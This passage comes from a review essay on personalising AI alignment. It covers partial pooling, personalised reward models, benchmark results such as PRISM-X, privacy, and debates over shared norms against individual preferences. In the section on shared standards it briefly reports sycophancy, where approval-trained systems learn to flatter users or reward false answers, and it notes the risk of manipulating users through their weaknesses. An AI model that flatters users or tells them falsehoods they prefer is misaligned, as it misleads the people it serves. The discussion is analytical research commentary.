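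Adding more attributes might eventually separate the camps, but the groups soon become too small for reliable estimates. A survey of 1,500 people divided by five age bands, two genders, three levels of education and four religions has 120 groups, with an average of 12 or 13 people in each. An estimate that half of such a group wants caveats has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points.

Defenders of group-level methods can reply that modelling individuals is even harder. Sorensen and colleagues note that estimating each person's preferences precisely may take a lot of data, and that grouping people by characteristics such as nationality could reduce the amount needed. Kumar and colleagues chose communities because they couldn't collect enough data on individuals, and because community votes reveal less about any one person. In Srewa and colleagues' design, each group keeps its own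 data and sends only scores to the developer.

The argument about data is convincing when a system has little data about a user. The argument about privacy is weaker, because a system that adapts to a user's group must be given that group or infer it, and a person's religion or political forum can be more sensitive than a preference for short answers. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that community names can expose people's beliefs, and warn that a model that follows a community's taste may create echo chambers and alienate members who disagree with the majority. MaxMin-RLHF doesn't require users to disclose their group, but it links together the choices each judge makes during training, and it gives every user the same compromise.

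## Can group data help a model learn one person's preferences?

Defenders of group-level methods are right that group data can help, because a system knows almost nothing about a new user. The system can start from the group's average and rely on it less as the user answers more questions, a method that statisticians call partial pooling. The average soon matters little, but other people's data stay useful for longer because they show which tastes tend to go together.

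### Partial pooling

Suppose a system is estimating how many caveats Rosa wants in answers about medicines. Partial pooling takes a weighted mix of the mean of her own answers and the mean of her group:

$$\text{estimate} = w\,\bar{x}_{\text{own}} + (1-w)\,\bar{x}_{\text{group}},\qquad w=\frac{n\tau^2}{n\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of answers she has given, τ² is the variance of lasting preferences within her group, and σ² is the variance of the noise in a single answer. The weight *w* is 0 before she answers anything and approaches 1 as her answers accumulate. It rises slowly if answers are noisy and quickly if the group's members differ a lot, since the average is then a poor guide to individual members.

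The weight also equals *n*/(*n* + σ²/τ²), so the group average counts as much as σ²/τ² of Rosa's own answers. If people's lasting preferences have a total variance of 1, with 0.15 between groups and 0.85 within them (τ²), and σ² is 1.7, the group average counts as much as two answers. Rosa's age group wants 6 caveats on average, and she says 2. The estimate for her is 4.7 after one such answer, 4 after two and 2.7 after ten.

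The table gives the expected squared error over many people. If the variance around the starting mean is *v* (1 for the population mean, 0.85 for the group mean), the error after *n* answers is *v*σ²/(*nv* + σ²).

| Answers from the person | Own answers only | Own answers and population mean | Own answers and group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1.70 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
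| 5 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.170 | 0.145 | 0.142 |

Starting from the group mean instead of the population mean lowers the error by 0.15 for a new user, by about 0.03 after two answers, and by less than 0.004 after ten. In this example, knowing someone's group lowers the error as much as 0.3 of an extra answer would, however many answers they have already given. Even if groups explained half of the variation in lasting preferences, knowing the group would be worth only 1.7 answers.

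Most of the benefit of pooling comes from the overall average. After two answers, adding the population mean cuts the error from 0.85 to 0.46, and using the group mean instead cuts it only a little more. These errors are averages over many people, and the group mean makes the estimate worse for Rosa, who is unlike her age group. After one answer, her estimate is 4.7 if the system starts from her group's mean and 3.9 if it starts from the population mean.

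The example favors individual data by assuming that all the answers concern the same preference. A user's first ten conversations might cover ten subjects, none of them medicines. To use those conversations, the system has to know how preferences in one area relate to preferences in another.

### Learning from many users

Someone who dislikes caveats may also dislike long introductions. A personalised reward model can learn connections like this from many people and apply them to a newcomer. One common design gives every answer a few shared features and gives every person their own weights:

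$$r_i(\text{answer}) = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\theta_{ij}\,\psi_j(\text{answer})$$

The features ψ might correspond to length, formality or caution, though learned features rarely have such clear meanings. The weights θ record how much person *i* likes or dislikes each one. With ten features, the system has to learn ten numbers about Rosa instead of a whole reward model. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) takes this approach, which researchers call low-rank because *k* is small.

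Other methods differ mainly in how they represent a person. PAL describes each person as a mix of a few prototype users. Variational preference learning infers a hidden variable from a person's past comparisons and adjusts the scores to fit it, so it doesn't need to have seen that person in training. P-RLHF, which Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, introduced, learns a list of numbers for each user, called an embedding. It works like this:

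1. Give each user an embedding $e_u = e_0 + o_u$, where $e_0$ is common to everyone and $o_u$ is that user's personal offset. (In another version, each embedding is a weighted mix of a few shared vectors.)
2. Put the embedding in front of the text, as if it were an extra word, and have the language model process both and return a score.
3. Train the language model and the embeddings together, so that the answer a user chose scores higher when the model has that user's embedding.
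4. Train on the same comparison with only the common embedding, $e_0$, so that the model also learns what people share.
5. For a user who wasn't in the training data, use $e_0$.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to minimising

$$-\alpha\log P(\text{winner}\succ\text{loser}\mid e_u)-(1-\alpha)\log P(\text{winner}\succ\text{loser}\mid e_0)$$

over all the comparisons, where *P* is the Bradley–Terry probability and α sets how much the personal embeddings count. This resembles partial pooling, with $e_0$ as the average and $o_u$ as the person's deviation from it. But developers choose α by trial, whereas *w* follows from the variances and the number of answers.

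Li and colleagues tested reward models of this kind on human judgements of summaries. They trained the models on 23,292 comparisons by ten annotators, about 2,300 each, far more than most chatbot users would supply.

| Reward model | Accuracy for the ten annotators | Accuracy for other annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 60.3% | 59.2% |
| Personal offsets, α = 1 | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| Personal offsets, α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 60.7% |

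With α = 1, which drops step 4, the personalised model did worse than the pooled one. With α = 0.5, it did 1.45 percentage points better than the pooled model, both for the ten annotators and for annotators who were not in its training data. The improvement may therefore come from a better common embedding, so the experiment is weak evidence that the model learned how individual annotators differ.

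### The bias–variance trade-off

A reward model trained only on Rosa's choices has little bias but high variance, because a few unlucky answers can throw it off. A pooled reward model has low variance but is biased for anyone whose tastes are unusual. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, analysed methods that lie between these extremes. For *N* people who each make *n* comparisons, and *k* shared features, they proved a bound on how far a person's system falls short of the best one for that person. Leaving out constants and minor terms, it is

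$$\text{shortfall}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{k\,C}{N n}+\frac{k}{n}}$$

where *C* measures how complex the family of possible scoring rules is. The term with *N* in it comes largely from errors in the shared features, and it falls as more people contribute. The other term comes from estimating one person's weights, and only that person's own comparisons reduce it. Park and colleagues also proved that no method can avoid a shortfall of order √(*k*/*n*) in the worst case. Millions of other users can teach a system what people differ about, but they can't tell it where Rosa stands.

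Sharing features still greatly reduces the data needed. Suppose a language model represents each answer with 4,096 numbers and has 1,000 users. Separate linear reward models, one per user, would have about 4.1 million weights in total. With ten shared features, the total is about 51,000, or 51 per user. A similar bound applies to a new user who joins after the system has learned the features.

The proof assumes that the true preferences fit the shared features, and that people's tastes vary in every direction the features describe. So a system needs disagreement to learn the features, even though disagreement makes a single average less useful. If everyone in the data wants the same number of caveats, the system can't learn that people differ on this, and it will adapt poorly to a new user who wants none. A narrow sample of judges can therefore harm personalisation as well as the average.

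Developers can also sort people into clusters and train one model per cluster. Park and colleagues' bound for this method includes one term that grows with the number of clusters, because each cluster then has less data, and another for how much people differ from the rest of their cluster. Adding clusters reduces these differences but increases the estimation error. Collecting more comparisons per person doesn't remove the differences. If the clusters in the partial pooling example explained only 15% of the variation, giving everyone their cluster's average would leave an error of 0.85 regardless of how many answers each person gave, whereas partial pooling reaches 0.14 after ten answers.

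### Clusters of taste and demographic groups

Like MaxMin-RLHF, Park and colleagues' algorithm clusters people by their choices, without using age, country or any other attribute. Rosa might share a cluster with a 25-year-old programmer who also finds caveats tedious.

Such clusters can help predict a person's preferences even when demographic groups don't. In the earlier example with two equal camps, one wanting about 2 caveats and the other about 8, knowing a user's age doesn't help predict which camp she belongs to. Suppose the standard deviation within each camp is 1 and the noise in one answer has a standard deviation of 2. If a user answers 3, the odds are 11 to 1 that she belongs to the camp that wants few caveats.

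The best evidence from real people comes from *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024), which uses the World Values Survey. About 93,000 people answered an average of 242 survey questions each. For 800 of these people, the researchers gave various methods up to 200 of a person's answers and tested how well each method predicted that person's answers to other questions. The table shows accuracy when the researchers merged the possible answers into broad positions, such as satisfied or dissatisfied with life. Random guessing scores 45%.

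| Method | Information about the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer worldwide | None | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 31 demographic facts | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o | 200 answers | 63.5% |
| Trained model | 31 demographic facts | 68.0% |
| Copying the most similar respondent | 200 answers | 69.8% |
| Most common answer among similar respondents | 200 answers | 73.7% |
| Trained model | 200 answers | 74.7% |

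The trained models were versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Predictions based on demographic facts beat the worldwide majority answer by 3 points, and predictions based on a person's own answers beat it by almost 10. Looking up respondents with similar answers did nearly as well as the best trained model, without using demographic groups. People with similar answers may still share a demographic group, since people who agree about religion often come from the same country, but a system that groups people by their answers doesn't need to assume this.

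Even when given 200 of a person's answers, GPT-4o did worse than a method that ignored the person and always gave the most common answer. The gap was larger on finer-grained answers, at 35.6% against 48.7%. GPT-4o is an old model, though, and the interview study described earlier used a newer one and beat the most common answer by a wide margin.

Jiang and colleagues also found that 50 answers helped GPT-4o about as much as the demographic facts did (60.6% against 60.3%). In the partial pooling example, knowing the group helped less than one answer did. These results are compatible because the 50 answers were to different questions from those in the test. An answer about trust in science helps predict a person's view of divorce, but much less than an answer about divorce would.

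### A test with real users

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could give people chatbot answers they like, rather than predict their survey answers. The researchers invited back 530 of the 1,500 people who had each supplied about 46 ratings of chatbot answers for the PRISM dataset two years before. They used all 1,500 people's ratings to train two versions of a small Llama model, one on everyone's preferences together and one with a P-RLHF embedding for each person. Participants talked to both versions, the original model, and a model with a written description of them in its instructions, without knowing which was which.

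| Model | Share of first answers chosen as best | Rating compared with the original model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.0% | – |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |
| Trained on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Trained with personal embeddings | 31.8% | +5.8 |

Pooled training produced three-quarters of the improvement in ratings, and personal embeddings added about 1.5 points out of 100. After full conversations, participants ranked the personalised model first only slightly more often than the pooled one, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both models outperformed the original partly because they gave longer answers.

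Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already have been adapting to people through their questions. If people who ask about religion tend to want a different style from people who ask about software, a model can learn this without being told who is asking. The gap might also be larger with more ratings per person. Still, this is the most realistic of the three tests discussed so far and shows the smallest benefit from knowing the individual.

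Describing users in words lowered ratings. The model given demographic facts had an average rating of 52, and the model given a summary of the person's stated preferences and past ratings had 59, compared with 65 for the model with personal embeddings. Much of this drop is probably due to the shorter answers these models gave, and larger models may make better use of a description.

### Benchmarks with invented users

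Reported gains are much larger with simulated users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods on three benchmarks. In two of them, UF-P-2 and UF-P-4, the users care about different aspects of answer quality. In PersonalLLM, each user is a different combination of existing reward models. The table gives the accuracy of some of these methods with a half-billion-parameter Qwen model.

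| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| Variational preference learning | 50.2% | 57.7% | 50.1% |
| Past comparisons in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| P-TTT, the researchers' own method | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

On two of the benchmarks, a pooled reward model did no better than chance, as one would expect if the invented tastes cancel out, as in the populations with opposite preferences described earlier. Real people agree about far more. In Li and colleagues' data, a pooled model was right 60% of the time, which left less for personalisation to add. The 25-point lead on UF-P-2 therefore shows that P-TTT can detect a person's preferences when those preferences are all that matters, but it doesn't predict how much real users would gain.

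The same study found a flaw in the simplest kind of personalisation, putting a user's past comparisons in the prompt. Wang and colleagues swapped the labels on those comparisons, so that every answer the user had chosen appeared as rejected. This reversed the user's apparent preferences, yet 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. The models had reached at least 97% accuracy on UF-P-2 during training, so they were using the past comparisons somehow. The researchers suspect that they relied on shortcuts such as the questions a user had asked.

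P-TTT instead stores each comparison in a small part of the model's weights, shifting them towards the model's internal representation of the chosen answer and away from that of the rejected one. Swapping the labels therefore exactly reverses the shift. When the labels were swapped, 78% of P-TTT's correct predictions changed. A developer could run this label-swap test on any personalised reward model to check that it has learned what a user likes and not only what she talks about.

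*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 2,830 users' questions, one per user. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met a list of the user's needs and another that deliberately did not. A pooled Bradley–Terry model was right for 59% of users. Variational preference learning was right for 65%, although it had gained nothing on Wang and colleagues' benchmarks, and PAL was right for 50%. Ma and colleagues had to adapt methods designed for several comparisons per user, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the methods learn from a person's choices.

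Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 75%, without any information about the users. Ma and colleagues intended the two answers to differ only in how well they suited the person, but human reviewers also rated the better-suited answers as more helpful in general (about 4.9 out of 5, against 4.3 to 4.6). A model can therefore do well on this benchmark by recognising what most people would prefer. Standard reward models became less accurate when given the user's past questions, though turning those questions into a list of likely needs first usually restored their accuracy.

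Once a system has learned a person's preferences, it also has to apply them. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this step separately by giving models the preferences directly. One set of profiles specified how helpful, correct, coherent, complex and long an answer should be, with five levels for each quality and so 3,125 possible profiles. A language model rated each answer on every quality, and the system picked the answer closest to the profile. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, this method picked the right answer 68% of the time on average, and 59% of the time on a similar test with six moral values. Putting the profile in the prompt and letting the model choose gave 57% and 55% on the two tests.

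In this study, the pooled baseline, an ordinary reward model, was right about as often as random choice. But the profiles cover every combination of levels, including people who want unhelpful and incorrect answers, and each combination counts equally. Few real users want such answers, so the test understates how well the baseline would do in practice. Adams and colleagues' more useful result is that a system that has a perfectly accurate profile can still often choose the wrong answer.

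Other benchmarks start from real people and have a language model play them. In one experiment in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, GPT-4o used the survey responses of the 1,500 PRISM participants to play them, producing about 110,000 preferences. To check how faithful this kind of role-play is, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play their returning participants and rank the same four models.

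| Who ranked the models | Share of trials that matched the participant's favourite |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the participant's conversations | 40% |
| The participant, using their ratings instead of their ranking | 69% |

Across all participants, however, the simulated rankings gave almost the same overall scores for the four models as the real ones (correlations of 0.98 and 0.99). Like the models with demographic profiles, the simulations were accurate for the population but poor for individuals. A method trained to predict a simulated Rosa's preferences may therefore learn how GPT-4o portrays a retired pharmacist instead of what Rosa prefers. Kirk and colleagues used simple role-play with an old model, and better simulations may match individuals more closely, but developers should check them against real people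 before relying on them.

### Noisy and changing preferences

The last row of the table also shows how noisy preferences are. Participants rated and ranked the same four conversations in the same session, and in 31% of trials the conversation they rated highest was not the one they ranked first. This inconsistency limits how accurately any reward model can predict choices. Noise also slows learning about a new user. If σ² in the partial pooling example were twice as large, the system would need twice as many answers to reach the same error.

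Preferences may also change after someone expresses them and before the system uses them. Suppose Rosa's present deviation from her group correlates at 0.9 with her deviation when she gave ten answers. The expected squared error is then 0.28 instead of 0.14, and no number of old answers can bring it below 0.16. The best weight on her own answers falls from 0.83 to 0.75, so the group average should get more weight as her answers age.

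Stated preferences seem fairly stable. Kirk and colleagues showed participants what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their views. But people may agree too readily with their own words, and 47% made edits, mostly small, when given the chance. General views like these may also change more slowly than preferences for particular kinds of answer.

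### What personal data cost in privacy

To learn about individuals, a system must link each choice to the person who made it. Jiang and colleagues warn that the resulting records can be deeply private, and that people may reveal even more to a system that seems to share their values. An embedding that predicts a user's answers about religion or politics contains information about her views, so it isn't anonymous just because it is a list of numbers. Deleting the embedding doesn't remove what the shared model learned from her choices.

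People mind some sources of data more than others. Kirk and colleagues' participants rated how acceptable they found six ways to personalise a chatbot, on a scale from 0 to 100. Methods based on what users deliberately tell the system, such as ratings of its answers, averaged 74. Methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics, chat history or psychological traits averaged 53.

For a single preference, partial pooling also favors asking the user directly. If knowing Rosa's group is as informative as 0.3 of an answer from her, a developer learns more about how many caveats she likes by asking her once than by collecting her age, religion and ethnicity. The case for demographic data is stronger when a system has to guess about many subjects before a user has said anything about them, but that is also when it is most likely to be wrong about that user.

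## When should shared norms outweigh individual preferences?

Better predictions of people's preferences can't settle whether a system should follow the user, the average of some group, or a rule that applies to everyone. The main positions agree more than one might expect about tone and length, but they differ over moral questions and who gets to set the limits.

### The case for following the individual

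Gârbacea argues that pooled preferences serve an "average user" who may not exist. Her argument gets stronger as the number of preferences grows. If 60% of people share the majority's taste on each of five unrelated matters, such as formality and length, only 8% share it on all five. With ten matters, the figure is 0.6%, so a system that always sides with the majority fully suits almost nobody.

Rosa thinks adapting to each user helps people with unusual tastes without making anyone else worse off. If she gets an answer without caveats in a private chat, another user can still get one with them. Adapting also respects her autonomy, because nobody imposes the majority's taste on her.

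Under what Gârbacea calls bounded personalisation, style, tone and level of expertise can vary freely because they mainly affect the user. Answers on sensitive or value-laden topics can vary only with safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the system has learned about them. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and the treatment of content that could harm others stay the same for everyone. Kirk and colleagues had already proposed "personalisation within bounds" in 2023. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) summarises their proposal as letting people adapt a model to their liking as long as they don't break certain community values or rules.

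One defence of pooled systems is that they already work well enough. Gârbacea objects that satisfied users have never tried personalised ones, and she cites gains of 15% to 30% from personalisation on the LaMP benchmark. But participants in PRISM-X did try personalised systems, and personal embeddings raised their ratings by only about 1.5 points out of 100. The benefit may be larger for people with very unusual tastes, but it isn't yet large for the typical user.

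A more serious reply is that individual preferences can't supply the limits. A rule that safety-critical information must stay the same for everyone is a shared norm, and some users would vote against it. Gârbacea accepts this and wants people to set the limits through transparent deliberation that others can contest, much as legal systems make rules for citizens with different values. Her position therefore needs an account of how people agree on norms, and her dispute with defenders of shared standards is mostly about how much those norms should cover.

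### The case for shared standards

The claim that nobody loses from personalisation holds only when the user bears all the effects. Someone who asks for help writing a cruel message about a colleague may be delighted with the result, but a reward model trained on that user's choices contains no information about what the colleague wants.

Factual accuracy is another reason for shared norms, because people sometimes reward false answers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 conversations from the PRISM dataset and found 12 answers that made factual claims. Nine of those answers contained at least one error. In two cases, the user chose the answer with the most mistakes. Another user asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and regarded the correct answers as propaganda, so a system that learned from this user's reactions would become less accurate. The sample is small and the models are old,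 but any system that learns from approval has this problem when users can't recognise the truth or don't like it.

The same mechanism can produce flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. If a system learns from the approval of someone who likes agreement, training rewards agreement. Gârbacea herself warns that a company could use detailed knowledge of someone's weaknesses to persuade them, or gradually shift what they want towards what is profitable. A system that satisfies people's present tastes too well may also remove the friction that leads them to reconsider. If everyone gets information fitted to their existing beliefs, they may share too few facts for public debate.

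Uniform systems have versions of these problems too. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that researchers have found sycophancy in most models, and companies train most models on pooled preferences. Although a separate system for each person can drive opinions apart, one system for everyone can make them too similar. Gârbacea cites a 2026 study by Abdulhai and colleagues in which extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question.

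Her remedy is to satisfy each user's preferences but require that they encounter diverse views. She adds that many people would want this because they prefer not to live in a filter bubble. This is plausible, but it shows that a single user can have conflicting preferences. A man may sincerely ask for opposing arguments and then rate the answers that agree with him highest. The developer has to decide which preference counts, and more data about him won't settle it.

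### The case for norms over preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this kind of conflict is common, and that preferences are therefore the wrong target. People's preferences change as they learn and reflect, but also through addiction or adaptation to oppression. Following someone's current preferences risks manipulating them, and following the preferences they would have if better informed doesn't help when two informed versions of the same person disagree. Something other than preference has to determine which changes are acceptable.

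One proposal is to use the norms of a system's role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't assume that what you wanted last week is what you want today, leaves hard choices to you, understands the values behind your requests, and respects other people. The assistant still has to learn that a particular user dislikes caveats, but the norm determines what it does with this knowledge. If an angry user asks for help hurting someone, the assistant might try to dissuade the user or simply refuse.

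According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, RLHF already relies on shared norms more than its usual description suggests. OpenAI asked InstructGPT's contractors whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, rather than what they would enjoy. A contractor could find a rude answer funny and still rank it last. On this view, preference data such as these rankings are evidence about a shared standard.

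Averaging annotators' judgments is reasonable when they share a standard and make independent mistakes, but it fails when most of them miss the same thing. If most annotators don't recognise an antisemitic trope, hiring more annotators like them won't help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing annotators from the people the harm would affect most directly, partly because they tend to know more about it.

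In a 2025 talk, *Alignment is social*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield reached a similar conclusion from the way human societies work. She argued that societies get people to behave well through formal and informal institutions that classify conduct as acceptable or unacceptable, not by giving people the same preferences, or average ones. People adjust their behaviour to fit these classifications. A driver may badly want to park in front of a fire hydrant, but he knows a traffic warden would classify it as unacceptable. Hadfield proposes building AI agents that understand such classifications, training models to justify their behaviour in debate, and using juries to oversee it.

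Norms can be worse than the preferences of the people who live under them, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that many social norms are oppressive. Institutions in two countries may also judge the same conduct in opposite ways, and a chatbot with users in both can't defer to both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want AI systems to follow standards that the people affected have negotiated on fair terms, or at least would accept, rather than whatever norms already exist.

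### Why a negotiated norm is not an average

If half of all drivers prefer to keep left and half prefer to keep right, their average preference is the middle of the road. They need a single rule that everyone follows, and keeping to either side would work.

Unlike averaging, negotiation also gives people the power to refuse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can produce copyrighted short stories. Most say yes. Suppose that 95% of the people affected are readers and 5% are authors, and that they gain or lose the following amounts compared with a chatbot that produces no such stories.

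| | Any story on request | Only stories whose authors agree | No such stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reader | +10 | +6 | 0 |
| Each author | −5 | +1 | 0 |
| Average | **+9.25** | +5.75 | 0 |

The average favours giving readers any story they ask for. But if readers and authors can each refuse a deal, and refusal means no such stories, authors will reject that option. Both sides gain from the middle option, so they can agree on it. Adding readers would further raise the average for giving them any story, but authors would still have no reason to accept it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise suggest that copyright holders might have a veto.

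The worst-case rule discussed earlier would pick the same option here, but it requires a developer to measure readers' and authors' gains on a common scale. Each side can decide whether to accept a deal just by comparing it with what that side would get otherwise.

The starting point therefore matters a great deal. If the chatbot could go on copying stories after a refusal, readers would have no reason to give up anything, and the authors' veto would have no force. Someone has to decide who holds which rights before the negotiation begins. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that an agreement is fair only if people bargain from a fair position, but leave open what a fair position requires.

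People may also fail to agree. Where a system hardly affects outsiders, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that each party can run its own system for its own goals, which for matters of style is close to Gârbacea's position. Where it does affect outsiders, they hope for agreement on at least minimal safety standards. They also allow developers to use norms that people *would* agree on, without actual negotiations. But developers have to guess what those norms are, and surveys of group opinion are one of their few sources of evidence. An average can inform that guess, but it doesn't establish that people have consented, as a real agreement would.

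### What if a system simply follows the group?

Instead of negotiating norms, a developer could have a chatbot follow the majority view in each user's country. Even if Schwartz is right that national averages reflect a society's norms, an existing norm isn't necessarily one that everyone affected had a chance to reject. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) reports World Values Survey data in which 91% of New Zealanders said it is never justified for a man to beat his wife, compared with 23% of people in Tajikistan, where most chose an answer between "never" and "always". A chatbot that followed the majority there would tell a woman in Tajikistan that her husband may sometimes be justified in beating her.

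Zhou and colleagues looked for this problem in language models. They put World Values Survey questions to five models and measured how much more closely the answers matched those of people in WEIRD countries than those of people in other countries. Three models then judged, by majority vote, whether each answer violated any article of four human rights documents. The answers from BLOOM and Qwen, the least WEIRD models, were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. For example, BLOOM agreed that a man who can't father children is not a real man.

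The table shows the percentage of answers that the judges classed as violations, with the more WEIRD models first.

| Model | Universal Declaration | Asian declaration | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

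BLOOM and Qwen violated the Universal Declaration 2 to 4 percentage points more often than GPT-4, but only 1.7 and 0.1 points more often than GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD model overall. Results for the regional documents were mixed. Under the Arab charter, Qwen's violation rate was 2.4 points higher than GPT-3.5's but BLOOM's was 0.7 points lower, and under the Asian declaration GPT-3.5 had the most violations. The published percentages come in steps of about 0.3 points, which implies roughly 350 answers per model. The 3.7-point gap between BLOOM and GPT-4 under the Universal Declaration is therefore only about 13 answers.

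The judging is also less reliable than it looks. The three judges were GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, so they were partly judging their own answers. Their verdicts matched those of humans on 91% of 150 answers, but since only about 14% of answers were violations, a judge that passed every answer would have scored about 86%. Some of the answers counted as violations are claims about what happens, not endorsements of it. For example, GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates are prevented from running in elections "fairly often", and the judges counted this as a violation of political rights.

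The study shows that closeness to a population's opinions and respect for rights are separate properties, and that developers have to test for both. Its main limitation is that it didn't train any model to follow a group's average. The five models also differ in size, training data and much else, so the results can't show that representing more cultures causes rights violations. Nor do they show that people outside WEIRD countries reject human rights. The survey answers about wife-beating are a stronger argument against deferring to averages than the comparison of models is.

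The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a shared norm that wasn't produced by averaging preferences. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it, and a majority opinion in one country doesn't cancel it. Critics can fairly object that governments negotiated it and that many of the people whose rights were at stake had little say, but this is a reason to improve the negotiation, not to replace rights with survey results.

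### Is there a common core?

Norms would be much easier to negotiate if people already agreed on some of them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale looked for such agreement in 1,500 open answers from PRISM. Each answer described in a few sentences how an AI system should always behave. The participants were born in 75 countries, but *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) analyses ratings from 1,396 of them, who lived in only 35.

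Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, followed by friendliness at 23%. But the raw counts also show where people disagree.

| | People who wanted it | People who wanted the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 |
| Human-like behaviour | 131 | 76 |
| Guardrails on content | 106 | 38 |
| Influencing users' opinions | 12 | 265 |

Some people wanted a chatbot that would make them feel heard, an idea others found creepy. Some wanted protection from harmful content, which others called censorship. One person said that a book with detailed information about suicide methods had reduced their suicidal thoughts. No default will please everyone on these matters, but a setting that users can change might.

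Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that truthfulness, which looks like a common value, covers "potentially incompatible" ideas. Some people wanted expert consensus and reliable sources. Some wanted to hear all sides and judge for themselves, and one asked for different worldviews to have equal weight. Others wanted facts even if they were unpopular. If a user asks whether vaccines cause autism, a system that follows expert consensus will say no, while one that gives all sides equal weight will make the question look open.

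The conflict may be smaller than this suggests, because most people who asked for truthfulness didn't define it beyond words such as "factual" or "accurate". Citing sources, admitting uncertainty and describing real disputes among experts are also compatible with one another. The 49% figure probably underestimates how many people care about truth, since the answers averaged 40 words and people may leave out what they take for granted. The coding is also rough, as two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately (0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

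The two clearest points of agreement in the table are that a chatbot should tell the truth and that it shouldn't push its opinions on people. Both concern how the chatbot treats the user rather than any particular moral question, so people who disagree about abortion or immigration could accept both. If a common core exists, the data suggest looking for it in norms like these, although the sample can't show how widely they are shared by people who don't speak English or don't use online work platforms.

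Many participants also attached conditions to their requests, such as no abusive language "unless expressly requested". A written norm can record a default with an exception, which a choice between two answers can't. About 12% asked for some form of customisation, and 1% explicitly rejected it. Participants in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) also differed over whether a chatbot should share their values at all, rating the importance of value alignment at 54 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 26.

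### How developers combine public input, fixed rules and user choice

AI companies now write down many of their norms. Anthropic trains its models with Constitutional AI, a method in which a written list of principles guides the model's behaviour. Anthropic at first took these principles from documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and from the work of AI laboratories. *Collective Constitutional AI*, a 2023 project, used principles from members of the public instead. People could therefore argue about a rule and the reasons for it, which they can't do by choosing between two answers. But Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that all the participants were American.

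OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, to see whether they agreed with it. The procedure had four steps:

1. Participants ranked four answers to each of several prompts on subjects where people's values differ, and explained their rankings.
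2. A version of GPT-5 ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec.
3. Researchers, and in one version a reasoning model, used the disagreements to propose changes to the Model Spec.
4. OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally and adopted some of them.

Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, or criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data, so some of the agreement may reflect what people tend to like rather than what the Model Spec requires.

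OpenAI treated the results as advice. It was less willing to change rules that users and developers can't override, and it gave a good reason: people judged single answers for themselves, so their rankings didn't reflect risks such as mass political manipulation. But judging single answers also meant that participants never weighed one principle against another. OpenAI didn't show them the final proposals either. Because they couldn't refuse a deal, this was a consultation, not a negotiation in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' sense. OpenAI lists legitimacy among the project's limitations.

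In later work with the same prompts, OpenAI analysed how participants had rated individual criteria for a good answer. Each rating ran from "avoid this" to "do this" and included a strength from 0 to 10. These ratings provide some information that ordinary preference data lacks about why a person made a choice and how much they care.

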